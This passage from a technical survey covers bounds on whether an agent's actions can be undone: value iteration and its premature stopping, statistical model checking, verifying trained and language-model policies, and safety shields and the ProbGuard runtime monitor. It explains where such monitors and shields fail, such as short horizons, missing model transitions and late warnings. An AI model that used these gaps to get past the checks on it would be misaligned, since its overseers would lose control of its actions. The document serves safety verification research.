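For every push they sampled in Sokoban, a puzzle much like the Box board, Daum and colleagues proved that no undo plan works in all states. This is of little use to an agent deciding about a particular push, since many pushes are easy to undo from where the box stands. Some of the states in these proofs may also never occur in play. Daum and colleagues consider it more useful in practice to find the states in which an action can be undone, but they found this much harder. Their planner managed it for actions in only five of the benchmark worlds, and the plans mostly worked in half of the cases they distinguished.

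### What a game, a file system or a web service would need

The symbolic methods all need the actions as a logical formula, but a game simulator only computes the next state. An Atari 2600 has 128 bytes of working memory, and its processor goes through almost 20,000 clock cycles per video frame. Applying bounded model checking to one second of play would require translating the processor and the game's code into logic and then unrolling more than a million cycles. Explicit search is more realistic, since many simulators can save and restore a state, as in the robot tasks of Shaik and Venkataraman. It can find return paths, but it can prove that none exists only by exploring every reachable state.

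One can also write a small model by hand that contains only the boxes, doors and keys, and use any of these methods on it. The program can test a return path by replaying it in the simulator, so a path that exists only in the model only wastes time. A proof that no path exists cannot be tested this way, and it holds for the game only if the model allows every move that the game allows, including those that bugs make possible, such as slipping through a wall.

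A file system is more suitable because its operations have precise rules and each affects few files. The contents of a file can be arbitrarily long, but a model can treat each version as a single symbol and record only where copies of it exist. IC3 could then use an invariant such as "no reachable location holds the old version" to prove that overwriting a file is irreversible, since copying and renaming only work on versions that are already there. This proof fails if a colleague can restore the file from a laptop, so the modeler has to specify whose actions count.

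An estimator also needs a definition of when two states count as the same. If the system clock is part of the state, no action is reversible, because the clock never returns to an earlier value. Modification dates and logs raise the same problem. Leaving all of them out makes the search manageable and lets partial-order reduction treat actions as independent, but the estimator then can't detect damage to an audit log. An undo plan found in the model also has to work under real conditions that the model omits. For example, copying a backup into place may fail because the disk is full or the agent lacks permission.

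For a web service, the provider knows the rules but usually publishes only documentation. Daum and colleagues tested a hand-written model of 35 operations from Amazon's cloud computing service, such as starting a virtual machine or deleting a virtual disk. Their program classified all of them correctly in about 15 seconds. The problem was small because each operation involved an average of only 10 relevant facts and at most 22. One operation, which creates a group of machines that grows and shrinks with demand, had no exact undo, although a plan could always restore every fact that had been true.

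An earlier tool for the same service took 3 seconds but skipped some states, so it could wrongly report that an operation could be undone. It also raised false alarms when rules about which states can occur were not written into the model. For example, it reported that starting a stopped machine was irreversible because it considered stopped machines that still had an IP address, which never occur. Daum and colleagues derived such rules automatically from the model. However, analyzing the model cannot reveal effects missing from it, such as an email that the service sends to a customer. Checking whether an agent's tools include a working inverse for a call is a narrower problem, but it requires the same kind of knowledge.

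Services also respond in more than one way, and undoing a step can cost money. In an example from Canonaco and colleagues, a shopping agent tries to add an item to its cart, which fails if the item has sold out. Either way, the agent can get back to where it was at a cost of 1, by removing the item or searching again. Undoing an order costs at least 12 if the item has shipped: 10 for the return, and 1 each to find the item again and put it back in the cart. The analysis counts getting back to the earlier state as guaranteed, but the cost has no upper limit because the item may sell out again each time the agent tries to add it. The guarantee also assumes that an outcome that remains possible will eventually occur, which doesn't hold if the shop has sold its last unit for good. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent should ask a person before it takes an action if the cost of undoing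 it has no acceptable limit.

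## Probability bounds from partial exploration and sampling

A graph search can show whether a way back exists. If actions have uncertain outcomes, a designer usually also needs the probability that the best policy gets back, which is the undiscounted reachability R₁. Model checkers approximate this probability iteratively, and the result can be badly wrong if they stop too early.

### Stopping too early

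The standard method is value iteration. For a given target y, the program starts with L₀(y) = 1 and L₀(x) = 0 for every other state x. In each round it keeps the target at 1 and applies the backward calculation for reachability, without the discount, to all other states:

$$L_{i+1}(x) = \max_a \sum_z p(z \mid x,a)\, L_i(z)$$

L_i(x) is the highest probability with which any policy can get from x to y within i steps. It never exceeds R₁(x;y), so every round gives a sound lower bound. The usual rule is to stop once no value changes by more than a small tolerance. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024) note in *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* that popular model checkers had no sound stopping rule until about a decade ago.

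An estimate can be far from the true value even when it changes little between rounds. Suppose that at each step an agent reaches the target with probability 10⁻⁷, falls into a dead end with the same probability, and otherwise stays where it is. The two outcomes are equally likely, so R₁ is 0.5. The first round raises L from 0 to 10⁻⁷, so a program with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ stops and reports that value. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, it would stop at about 0.45. Some programs divide each change by the current value, and with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ they would stop at about 0.083. Getting within 10⁻⁶ of the true value would take about 66 million rounds.

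Real tools make the same mistake of stopping when the values change by less than a tolerance. Quatmann and Katoen (2018), in *Sound Value Iteration*, ran the widely used model checkers PRISM and Storm on a small MDP with a true value of 0.75. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, both returned 0.7248. On most benchmarks this stopping rule happens to give accurate answers, which is probably why it lasted so long, and some new programs still use it. Evangelidis, Vázquez and Gerasimou (2026), in *Accelerating Policy Synthesis in Large-Scale MDPs via Hierarchical Adaptive Refinement*, split MDPs of up to a million states into blocks and solve them up to twice as fast as PRISM, but their program uses the same rule.

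The harm from this underestimate depends on the target. If the target is the state before an action, the low value causes a false alarm, because the agent could return to that state half the time. If the target is a disaster, the program reports a one-in-two risk as one in ten million, and the agent goes ahead with the action.

### Adding an upper bound

Interval iteration computes an upper bound U alongside L. A graph search first finds the states with no path to the target, and the program sets U to 0 for those states and 1 for all others. It then applies the same update to U as to L. Updating upper bounds produces new upper bounds, so U never falls below R₁. The program stops when U and L are close enough at the state of interest.

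In the example above, the gap after i rounds is (1 − 2 × 10⁻⁷)ⁱ. Interval iteration still needs about 66 million rounds to place the value within 10⁻⁶, but it can't stop early and return 10⁻⁷ as the answer. On the MDP that misled PRISM and Storm, interval iteration gave a correct result after roughly 300,000 rounds.

Quatmann and Katoen's own method, sound value iteration, often needs fewer rounds. It keeps two numbers for each state s whose outcome is still open: g_k(s), the probability of reaching the target within k steps, and w_k(s), the probability that after k steps the agent has reached neither the target nor a dead end. For a fixed policy, the probability P(x) of ever reaching the target from x satisfies

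$$g_k(x) + w_k(x)\min_s \frac{g_k(s)}{1-w_k(s)} \;\le\; P(x) \;\le\; g_k(x) + w_k(x)\max_s \frac{g_k(s)}{1-w_k(s)}$$

To see why, let u be the highest probability of success from any open state. To succeed from the state with that probability, the agent must either do so within k steps or be in an open state afterwards, where its chance is at most u. So u ≤ g_k + w_k·u, which gives u ≤ g_k/(1 − w_k). The same argument with the lowest probability gives the lower bound. The example has only one open state, so both fractions equal 10⁻⁷/(2 × 10⁻⁷) = 0.5, and the method finds the exact answer in one round. With many open states, the fractions differ and the bounds converge more slowly. Quatmann and Katoen extend the method to MDPs and report an average speed-up of about 20 percent.

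Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019), in *Optimistic Value Iteration*, instead guess an upper bound and check it. Their program runs ordinary value iteration until the values seem to settle, adds a little to each, and applies the update to these guesses. If no guess rises, all of them are upper bounds, because the true probabilities are the smallest solution of the equations. In their example the true value is 0.5, and ordinary iteration with a tolerance of 0.05 stopped at 0.42. The program guessed 0.47, but the update raised this to 0.476, so it rejected the guess and continued with a smaller tolerance. Its next guess, 0.524, fell to 0.519, which proved that 0.524 is an upper bound. The method is fast when ordinary value iteration stops close to the true values, but otherwise it may need many attempts.

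### Where an agent can wait forever

An upper bound that starts at 1 can also get stuck there. Suppose an agent has damaged a file and has two possible actions. Waiting changes nothing, while a repair attempt restores the file half the time and destroys it the other half. The best chance of getting the file back is 0.5, and the lower bound reaches this value in one round. The upper bound follows

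$$U_{i+1} = \max\big(U_i,\; 0.5\cdot 1 + 0.5\cdot 0\big)$$

and stays at 1 in every round, because the value of waiting is simply the previous upper bound.

The cause is an end component, a set of states and actions in which an agent can stay forever and get from any state to any other. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014), in *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms*, show the same failure in a component with two states. They fix it by merging the component into one state and keeping only the actions that can leave it. In the file example, only the repair attempt remains, and the next update lowers U to 0.5. If no action can leave the component and the target isn't in it, the component's upper bound becomes 0.

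End components are very common in reversibility estimation, since any two cells that an agent can walk between form one. An agent that keeps choosing at random among a component's actions will eventually visit all of its states, so R₁ between any two of them is 1. The agent can therefore undo any action in an end component with certainty. Conversely, any action that the agent can undo with certainty, whatever its outcome, belongs to an end component. This property is what Med and colleagues call strong reversibility, applied to a single state. A program can check for it using only the set of possible transitions, without their probabilities.

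### Building only part of the model

All of these methods store values for every state, so very large models exhaust memory. Possible remedies are symbolic storage, abstraction, and bounded real-time dynamic programming. The last came from planning research, and Brázdil and colleagues adapted it in 2014 to work on any finite MDP.

The program starts at the state it has to evaluate, such as the state just after an action. At each step, it chooses the action with the highest upper bound, samples an outcome according to its probability, and adds the resulting state to the model if it is new. New states start with a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1. When the path reaches the target or a dead end, the program works backward along it, updating both bounds at each state. If a path gets too long, the program searches the visited states for end components and merges them. It keeps sampling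 paths until the two bounds at the starting state are nearly equal.

Chance affects only which states the program visits. The program calculates the bounds from the known probabilities, so they are certain to hold, not just likely to. Suppose an undo call restores a folder with probability 0.9, permanently loses it with probability 0.09, and leads with probability 0.01 to an error state that has thousands of possible continuations. The program can conclude that the chance of recovery is between 0.9 and 0.91 without exploring any of those continuations.

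Brázdil and colleagues tested the method on four families of models, most of them network protocols, with between 345,000 and 26.6 million states. On average their program visited about a thousandth of the states. On the largest model the fastest variant took 2.4 seconds, compared with 251 seconds for PRISM.

The variant that draws outcomes by their probability slowed down when important states were hard to reach. On that largest model, it took 67 seconds when a parameter made some transitions very unlikely and 11 seconds when it didn't. Choosing the outcome with the widest gap between its bounds avoided this slowdown, taking 2.4 and 2.8 seconds. A program can do this only if it knows the possible outcomes and can choose which one to follow.

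These savings depend on the agent being unlikely to reach the unexplored states, so they are largest when chance confines it to a small part of a large world. In a deterministic world, an agent can reach any reachable state with certainty, so if even one is unexplored, its upper bound of 1 carries over to the starting state. To prove that there is no way back, the program would have to visit every reachable state. A short invariant from IC3 is much better suited to that proof.

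The faster numerical methods do not combine well with partial exploration. Brázdil and colleagues (2024) explain that sound value iteration has to update all states together, and that optimistic value iteration has no running upper bound to guide the choice of actions.

### From bounds to a shield

A shield is a program that stops an agent from taking actions whose risk is too high. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present TempestPy, a software library that computes shields from a model of the environment and attaches them to standard training code. They define the risk of action a in state s as

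$$\mathrm{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{z} p(z \mid s,a)\; P_{\min}(z)$$

where P_min(z) is the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state from z that any policy can achieve. The risk is therefore the danger that remains even if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards.

The user sets a risk threshold δ. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of actions with risk at most δ to choose from. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the action if its risk is above δ. If no action meets the threshold, the pre-shield allows those with the lowest risk so that the agent can still act.

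When the exact risk is unknown, a cautious shield should allow an action only if an upper bound on its risk is at most δ. Ordinary value iteration doesn't provide such a bound. If the target in the example with chances of 10⁻⁷ per step is a disaster, a shield that uses ordinary value iteration and a threshold of 5 percent would allow an action whose true risk is 50 percent. TempestPy uses sound methods by default.

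A shield that protects reversibility needs a lower bound instead. It should allow action a in state x if

$$\sum_z p(z \mid x,a)\, L(z;x) \ge 1-\delta$$

where L(z;x) is a lower bound on R₁(z;x). Ordinary value iteration is good enough here, because it gives a sound lower bound whenever it stops. Stopping early can make the shield block too much, but never too little.

A short time limit can also exclude most of the long-term risk. Pranger and Könighofer's example configuration sets a threshold of 5 percent for the probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps. If the chance of the disaster is 10⁻⁷ per step, the risk over 15 steps is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. A shield could calculate this correctly and allow the action, even though the disaster eventually happens with probability one half. The threshold also applies to each action separately, so it doesn't limit the total risk of everything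 the agent does.

The guarantee holds only for the model, which someone usually has to write. To keep the model small, the designer includes only the features that matter for safety, then writes a function that maps the agent's observations to model states. The library generates models automatically for a family of gridworlds. In other environments, a missing transition or a mistake in the mapping can make a shield allow a dangerous action, even if the program computes the model's bounds correctly.

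### When the probabilities are unknown

The transition probabilities are often unknown, but a program can try actions and record what happens. Statistical model checking draws conclusions from these samples. Its results are usually PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantees: the estimate is within a stated error of the true value with at least a stated confidence, such as 95 percent.

What a program can prove depends on what it knows beforehand. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, distinguish these settings:

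- In a white-box setting, the program knows all transition probabilities.
- In a grey-box setting, it knows which outcomes each action can have, but not how likely they are.
- In a black-box setting, it doesn't know the possible outcomes either, but it may have a number p_min such that every possible transition has at least that probability.

All of them require the program to know which actions are available and which state it is in, and to be able to return to the starting state to draw another sample. An irreversible action prevents that return. In practice, the tests therefore have to run in a simulator or on a disposable copy of the system, and the guarantee applies to the simulator or copy.

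The program builds an interval MDP from the samples, in which each transition has a range of possible probabilities instead of a single value. It then calculates the best policy's chance of success under the least and most favourable probabilities in these ranges. This model includes all the agent's possible actions, unlike a Markov model learned from one trained agent's traces, which includes only the actions that agent chose.

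Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, do this by giving each outcome a cautious minimum probability. If action a led from s to t in a fraction f of n trials, the minimum is

$$\hat p(t \mid s,a) = \max\left(0,\; f - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}\right)$$

where δ is now the permitted probability of error. These minimums add up to less than 1. The program assumes that the missing probability leads to certain failure when it computes the lower bound, and to certain success when it computes the upper bound.

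In one example, an action leads to the goal or to a dead end with equal probability, and five trials happen to give one success and four failures. With δ at 0.1, the correction subtracted from each observed frequency is 0.48, so the lower bound is 0 for success and 0.32 for failure. This puts the upper bound on the probability of success at 0.68. After 500 trials, the interval for that probability is roughly 0.45 to 0.55. The sampling method in the 2014 paper by Brázdil and colleagues would have needed more than a billion steps before its first update.

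### What finite samples cannot settle

Suppose an undo call fails 1,000 times in a row. If each attempt has an independent one-in-a-million chance of working, an agent that keeps trying will eventually succeed, so R₁ is 1. If the call can never work, R₁ is 0. The 1,000 failures barely help to tell these cases apart, because they would occur with probability 99.9 percent in the first case and 100 percent in the second. Any finite run of failures is likely if the chance of success is small enough. Kueffner and colleagues make the same point with a coin that has only come up tails, and conclude that without further knowledge no PAC guarantee for unlimited time is possible in general.

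This is a good reason to use the discounted measure instead. With γ_r at 0.99, the reachability is about 0.0001 in the first case and 0 in the second, so mistaking one for the other hardly matters. As in bounded model checking, discounting gives late arrivals almost no weight, so samples of limited length are enough for a guarantee, even if nobody knows the smallest transition probability.

For the undiscounted measure, knowing p_min is enough. If an action has an outcome that the program hasn't seen, the probability of missing it in n trials is at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. To bring this below δ, the program needs

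$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-p_{\min})}$$

trials. With δ at 0.001, that is 688 trials if p_min is 0.01, but about 6.9 million if p_min is 10⁻⁶. To prove that a group of states is a trap, the program has to try each relevant action in each of these states that often. For a web service, a complete list of possible responses may be easier to obtain than a credible value for p_min.

Ashok and colleagues measured how much it helps to know the number of possible outcomes of each action. They ran their program for 30 minutes on each of 16 benchmarks, first with that number known and then with only p_min. The table shows some of the results. An interval of width 1 gives no information about the probability.

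| Benchmark | States | Explored, grey box | Explored, black box | Interval width, grey box | Interval width, black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rabin-3 | 27,766 | 7% | 4% | 0 | 0.026 |
| pacman | 498 | 18% | 47% | 0.0006 | 0.009 |
| philosophers-3 | 956 | 56% | 21% | 0 | 1 |
| wlan-0 | 2,954 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.87 |
| firewire | 83,153 | 55% | first phase unfinished | 0.006 | 1 |

When the number of outcomes was known, the interval was narrower than 0.01 on 15 of the 16 benchmarks. When only p_min was known (the black-box setting), it was narrower than 0.1 on six and had a width of 1 on five. On wlan-0, the program visited every state in both settings, but in the black-box setting it still could not rule out further outcomes with enough confidence.

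Kueffner and colleagues later found that the original code did not properly divide the permitted error between repeated calculations, so some of these intervals may be narrower than they should be. Correcting this would not improve the black-box results.

### Checking the same data repeatedly

Most procedures for unknown MDPs draw some samples, compute intervals for the transition probabilities and solve the resulting interval MDP. If the bounds are too wide, they draw more samples and repeat the process. In June 2026, Kueffner and colleagues pointed out that many of these procedures use the whole permitted error probability in every round, and listed six earlier papers whose correctness proofs fail for this reason.

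An interval may have a 95 percent chance of containing the true value after 100 samples and also after 200, but a lower chance of containing it both times. The procedure also uses the interval to decide when to stop, so it is more likely to stop when the data look unusually clear. Kueffner and colleagues prove that with standard intervals and a small enough permitted error, there are cases where the interval is certain to exclude the true value eventually if sampling never stops. The law of the iterated logarithm implies that the running average keeps leaving any band around the true value that narrows in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of samples.

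This invalidates the proofs, but the published numbers may still be right. Most of the programs use the Hoeffding bound, which gives very wide intervals, and Kueffner and colleagues found no case in which such a program reliably failed. Earlier research had already shown that stopping this way can break the guarantee for the tighter Clopper–Pearson interval.

A simple fix is to divide the permitted error among the checks. For example, the i-th check can use a share of 6/(π²i²), which gives 61 percent to the first check and 15 percent to the second. The shares never add up to more than 1, however many checks there are. But this treats each check as a new experiment, even though the checks share most of their data.

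A confidence sequence makes better use of the data. It is a series of intervals with a stated probability that all of them contain the true value, so the program can look after every sample and stop whenever it likes. One way to construct it is to bet against each candidate value q. Before each trial, the program predicts the probability of success from the earlier trials. After the trial, it multiplies its capital by

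$$\frac{\text{predicted probability of the observed outcome}}{\text{probability of that outcome if } q \text{ were true}}$$

If q is the true value, this is a fair game, so the chance that the capital ever grows from 1 to 1/δ is at most δ. The program rules out q when the capital reaches 1/δ.

Suppose an undo call fails 100 times in a row and the permitted error is 5 percent. If the program starts by treating all success rates as equally likely, the probabilities it assigns to the 100 failures multiply to 1/101. It can then rule out every success rate q for which (1 − q)¹⁰⁰ is below 0.05/101, which means every rate above 7.3 percent. A tester who had decided beforehand to stop after exactly 100 trials could rule out every rate above 3.0 percent, because that bound only has to hold at trial 100, while the program's bound has to hold whenever testing stops.

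Kueffner and colleagues compared 20 methods on 16 models. Their best method estimates the average value of an action's outcomes without first estimating each outcome's probability. On average, it needed 1.3 times as many samples as whichever method needed the fewest on each model. A corrected version of the program by Ashok and colleagues needed 50 times as many, which is where the reported 50-fold saving comes from. Other variants of the earlier approach needed between 5.9 and 23 times as many, so part of that saving comes from comparing with an especially inefficient method. Kueffner and colleagues' best method also ran out of time on one model.

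### Rare outcomes

Estimating an outcome's probability requires observing it first, even with better statistics. A one-in-a-million outcome takes about 3 million trials to observe with 95 percent confidence. Yet if agents make the same call a million times a day, it will happen about once a day. States that come late in a long chain of unlikely events are even harder to observe, because every simulation has to start from the beginning.

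Two established techniques, importance sampling and importance splitting, can help estimate the probability of rare events. Importance sampling makes rare transitions more frequent in the simulator and gives those runs less weight to compensate. Importance splitting copies runs that have come close to the rare event and continues each copy separately. Importance sampling requires control over the simulator's probabilities, and splitting requires the ability to save and restore its state. A live web service normally allows neither. Brázdil and colleagues (2024) leave more advanced handling of rare events to future work.

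### Sampling whole policies

If a model is too large to store even the visited part, a program can sample policies instead. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) represents each policy by a 32-bit number. Whenever the simulation reaches a state with several possible actions, the program combines the policy's number with a description of the state, scrambles them with a hash function, and uses the result to pick an action. The same policy therefore always makes the same choice in the same state. Because the program stores no table of choices, memory use stays constant even if the model has billions of states.

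The program simulates each sampled policy many times to estimate its probability of reaching the target. A lower bound on any sampled policy's probability is also a lower bound on R₁, which can be enough to show that an action is reversible. But sampling can't provide a useful upper bound in finite time, because the program may have missed a better policy. D'Argenio and colleagues note that finding the probability of drawing an optimal policy is essentially as hard as the original problem.

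Policies that undo an action can be extremely rare. If getting back requires the right choice among four actions in each of 20 states, only one policy in 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, succeeds. There are about 4.3 billion 32-bit numbers, so the chance that at least one of them represents such a policy is roughly 1 in 256. A program could therefore try every number and find no way back even though the action is reversible.

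Trying many policies can also produce false clearances. If a program tests 1,000 policies and each estimate has a 5 percent chance of error, an average of up to 50 lower bounds may be too high, and the policy that looks best is especially likely to have one of them. D'Argenio and colleagues therefore divide the total permitted chance of error among all the policies they test. With a total of 5 percent and 1,000 policies, each estimate is allowed a 0.005 percent chance of error.

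## Model checking the behaviour of one trained agent

Bounds on R₁ have to hold for every policy an agent could follow. A trained agent follows only one, and a program can often check that policy in a world too large for checking them all. The result covers only what this agent will do, and a better agent might be able to do more.

### From a decision process to a chain

In an MDP, the next state depends partly on a choice that nobody has made yet. A policy makes that choice. If π(a|x) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state x, the agent moves from x to z with probability

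$$p_\pi(z \mid x) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\, p(z \mid x,a)$$

Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, give an example in which the action "up" leads from A to B with probability 0.2 and the policy picks "up" 30 percent of the time. This contributes 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 to the probability of moving from A to B. With every choice settled in this way, the MDP becomes a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them. The probability R_π(x;y) that the agent ever gets from x to y then satisfies, for every x other than y,

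$$R_\pi(x;y) = \sum_z p_\pi(z \mid x)\, R_\pi(z;y)$$

This is the equation for R₁ without the maximum over actions. Fixing the policy can also remove states. A taxi that always takes the same street to the petrol station never visits the other streets, so a program that checks this taxi can leave them out.

### Building only the states that the agent reaches

*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that builds the chain without first building the whole MDP. The user supplies a trained neural network and a formal model of the environment. The tool inputs the starting state to the network, which outputs an action. It looks up the possible outcomes of that action in the model, adds them to the chain, and ignores all other actions. It repeats this for each new state until no more appear, then passes the chain to the Storm model checker, which computes the probability in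 question. The tool uses only the network's output actions, so the number of layers and neurons doesn't matter.

The table shows how much smaller the chain was than the full MDP in some of their tests.

| Environment | States, MDP | States, chain | Transitions, MDP | Transitions, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | 39,608 | 507 |
| Stock market | 14,760 | 130 | 89,506 | 377 |
| James Bond (Atari) | 172,032 | 159,744 | 3,182,592 | 1,105,920 |
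| Collision avoidance, 10 × 10 | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 118,595,768 | 29,256,683 |
| Collision avoidance, 12 × 12 | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | 359,797,152 | 89,198,366 |

The saving is largest where the agent's own choices decide most of what happens, as in the taxi task. On the collision board, the agent has to avoid two moving obstacles. The three objects can be arranged on a 10 × 10 board in 100³ = 1,000,000 ways, which is exactly the number of states in the chain, so the policy seems to rule out none of them. It does remove three quarters of the transitions, which was enough for Storm to finish the chain on a laptop with 8 GB after running out of memory on the full model. The 11 × 11 board also worked, but the 12 × 12 board failed. Building the chain for the 10 × 10 board took 3,106 seconds, and checking it took 226 seconds. A file server on which colleagues keep working alongside the agent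 would probably resemble the collision board more than the taxi task.

The 2022 version followed only the network's highest-rated action. Many trained policies choose at random among several actions, so Gross and Spieker expand every action with a nonzero probability. On a model of the Atari game Crazy Climber, in which a climber must dodge falling objects, the old method gave a collision probability of 0 and the new one gave 1. An action the agent rarely takes can make a collision certain if the game goes on long enough. The full check covered 40,960 states instead of 8,192 and took 22 minutes instead of two and a half. On two other games, both methods gave the same probabilities.

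*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) applies the tool to treatment decisions in intensive care. Its model of treatment is small enough for Storm to check every possible policy, but according to the study, only the chain may be feasible to check in larger environments.

### Language models as policies

In October 2025, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, extended COOL-MC to language models. They define the policy as

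$$\pi(s) = O(f(I(s)))$$

where I turns the state into a prompt, f is the language model, and O turns the reply into an action. In Frozen Lake, for example, an agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid of slippery ice with four holes. The prompt explains the rules, gives the agent's position and asks for one of four directions. If a reply contains no valid action, the program can substitute a default. Fixed random seeds ensure that the same prompt always gets the same reply.

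They tested five small open models, with roughly 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, against policies trained by deep reinforcement learning. The table gives the probability of failure in each task.

| Policy | Taxi: runs out of fuel | Frozen Lake: falls into the water | Stock market: goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | no result after 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
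| Gemma 3n | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Deep reinforcement learning | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

Some of the zeros are weak evidence of good performance. Mistral's chain on Frozen Lake has only four states, while the goal is six moves from the start, so the agent never reaches it. One would expect four states and ten transitions if the model answered "up" everywhere and the agent slid back and forth along the top edge. Similarly, an agent in the trading task can avoid bankruptcy by never buying anything. DeepSeek's zero in the taxi task comes from a chain of six states in which two of the model's replies were invalid. All five models were small enough to run on an ordinary computer, so their scores are a poor guide to what current language models can do.

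Speed is a more lasting problem. The DeepSeek model reasons at length before answering, and building and checking its 17-state chain on Frozen Lake took 15,276 seconds, about 15 minutes per state. Even at one second per reply, querying a language model in each of the collision board's million states would take more than eleven days.

Fixing the seed also changes what the program verifies. A deployed model usually picks its words at random, so its behaviour may differ from the seeded version's as much as the two Crazy Climber results differ from each other. The method for random policies requires the probabilities of alternative replies, which the software that ran the models did not provide.

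### Agents that remember

Each of these prompts describes only the current state, so the policy is memoryless, and its choice in a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there. A real language agent carries a long record of messages and tool results, which affects what it does next. Suppose an undo call works half the time. A memoryless agent that retries after one failure will retry after every failure, so its chain gives a restoration probability of 1. An agent that remembers its failures and gives up after the third has a restoration probability of only 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875.

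Making the record part of the state can restore the Markov property. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) proves that a language model with a limited context window is exactly a Markov chain if each state is the entire text in the window. For GPT-3, the paper estimates about 10⁹⁶³² transitions with nonzero probability, far more than the 89 million at which COOL-MC failed.

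Reversibility adds a further difficulty because the text only gets longer until the window is full, so the agent cannot return to an earlier state of this chain before then. For example, an agent that has deleted and restored a file still has both steps in its context. The target therefore has to be the set of all states in which the outside world is as it was, whatever the agent's context contains.

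*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) lists verifying policies that depend on history as an open problem. Existing methods either analyse one decision at a time or merge the agent's internal memory states into groups, whose number can grow exponentially with memory size or task length.

A language model can also design the policy without being involved when the policy runs. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (November 2026), Gross had DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro write every weight of small neural networks, with at most two hidden layers of 32 neurons each. The language model receives the environment's formal model and the requirement, and writes the weights as numbers. It can then correct the network, first using a list of states where the network chose badly and then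 using Storm's check of the resulting chain. The finished network is memoryless and always gives the same answer in a given state, so the chain describes its behaviour exactly.

In all 18 runs, on three tasks with up to 14,551 states, the first network already achieved the highest success probability possible for any policy. On Frozen Lake that probability is 0.822, which suggests that the earlier trained baseline, with a 0.18 chance of falling in, was about as good as possible.

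The final check is necessary because a network can choose an optimal action in almost every state and still fail the task. In a harder test, a taxi had to complete two jobs without ever carrying a passenger on fewer than 4 units of fuel. In one run, the correction step raised the share of states with an optimal action from 37.9 to 98.4 percent, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell from 1 to 0. One round of feedback from Storm repaired the network. Some other networks chose well in only 39 percent of states but still completed two jobs with certainty, because their mistakes were in states that didn't affect the outcome. A verified result can also fail once the task goes on longer than the model did. Two of six networks written for two jobs had probability 0 of completing a third.

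### ProbGuard: a chain learned from recordings

COOL-MC needs a formal model of the environment, and no such model exists for most environments where language agents work. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) instead learns a Markov chain from recordings of the agent.

An expert first chooses yes-or-no predicates that matter for safety. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for more than ten minutes. The program reduces each moment of a recording to the values of these predicates, so three predicates give at most eight abstract states. The expert marks some states as unsafe, such as the one in which the stove is on and the robot has been away for more than ten minutes. The expert also writes a rule that excludes impossible transitions. In the driving tests, for example, a car that has crashed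 cannot later reach its destination.

The program then counts transitions. If the recordings contain n_ij moves from state i to state j and n_i moves out of i in total, the estimated probability of a permitted transition is

$$\hat p(j \mid i) = \frac{n_{ij}+\alpha}{n_i + k_i\,\alpha}$$

where k_i is the number of permitted transitions from i and α is 1. Forbidden transitions get probability 0. This is Laplace smoothing, and it gives a small probability to every transition that is possible but absent from the recordings.

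While the agent runs, the monitor determines the current abstract state s and asks the model checker PRISM for

$$P_{\text{safe}}(s) = P(\text{the chain never enters an unsafe state} \mid s)$$

If P_safe falls below a threshold θ, the monitor intervenes. In one example, P_safe is 0.86 and θ is 0.9, so the monitor adds a warning to the agent's prompt that names the rule, the current state and the predicted risk. The monitor can also stop the agent. The program can calculate these probabilities in advance, and each lookup then takes less than 50 milliseconds with 32 abstract states.

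Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, using 30 recordings per task. Without the monitor, 40.63 percent of runs were unsafe and 59.38 percent completed the task. Warnings at a threshold of 0.9 cut unsafe runs to 14.07 percent, a 65.37 percent reduction, and completed runs to 47.74 percent, which is 80.4 percent of the baseline. Stopping the agent at the same threshold cut unsafe runs to 2.60 percent and completed runs to 10.42 percent. Stopping it at a threshold of 0.5 left 21.35 percent of runs unsafe and 41.14 percent completed, worse on both measures than warnings at 0.9.

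At least 38 percent of the runs with warnings were safe but incomplete, so part of the gain in safety came from tasks that the agent never finished. Wang and colleagues didn't compare the warnings with a general safety reminder at every step, which might have produced some of the same improvement.

They tested the same method on Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. The monitor gave a warning before the violation in all seven scenarios. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe drives, and its warnings came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds before the violation. Three of the seven warnings came less than a second before, and the shortest lead was less than the roughly 0.1 seconds the monitor takes for one calculation. The false-alarm rate was 75 percent at a threshold of 0.5 and 100 percent at 0.7, the threshold required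 for the longest lead of 38.66 seconds.

### What the PAC guarantee covers

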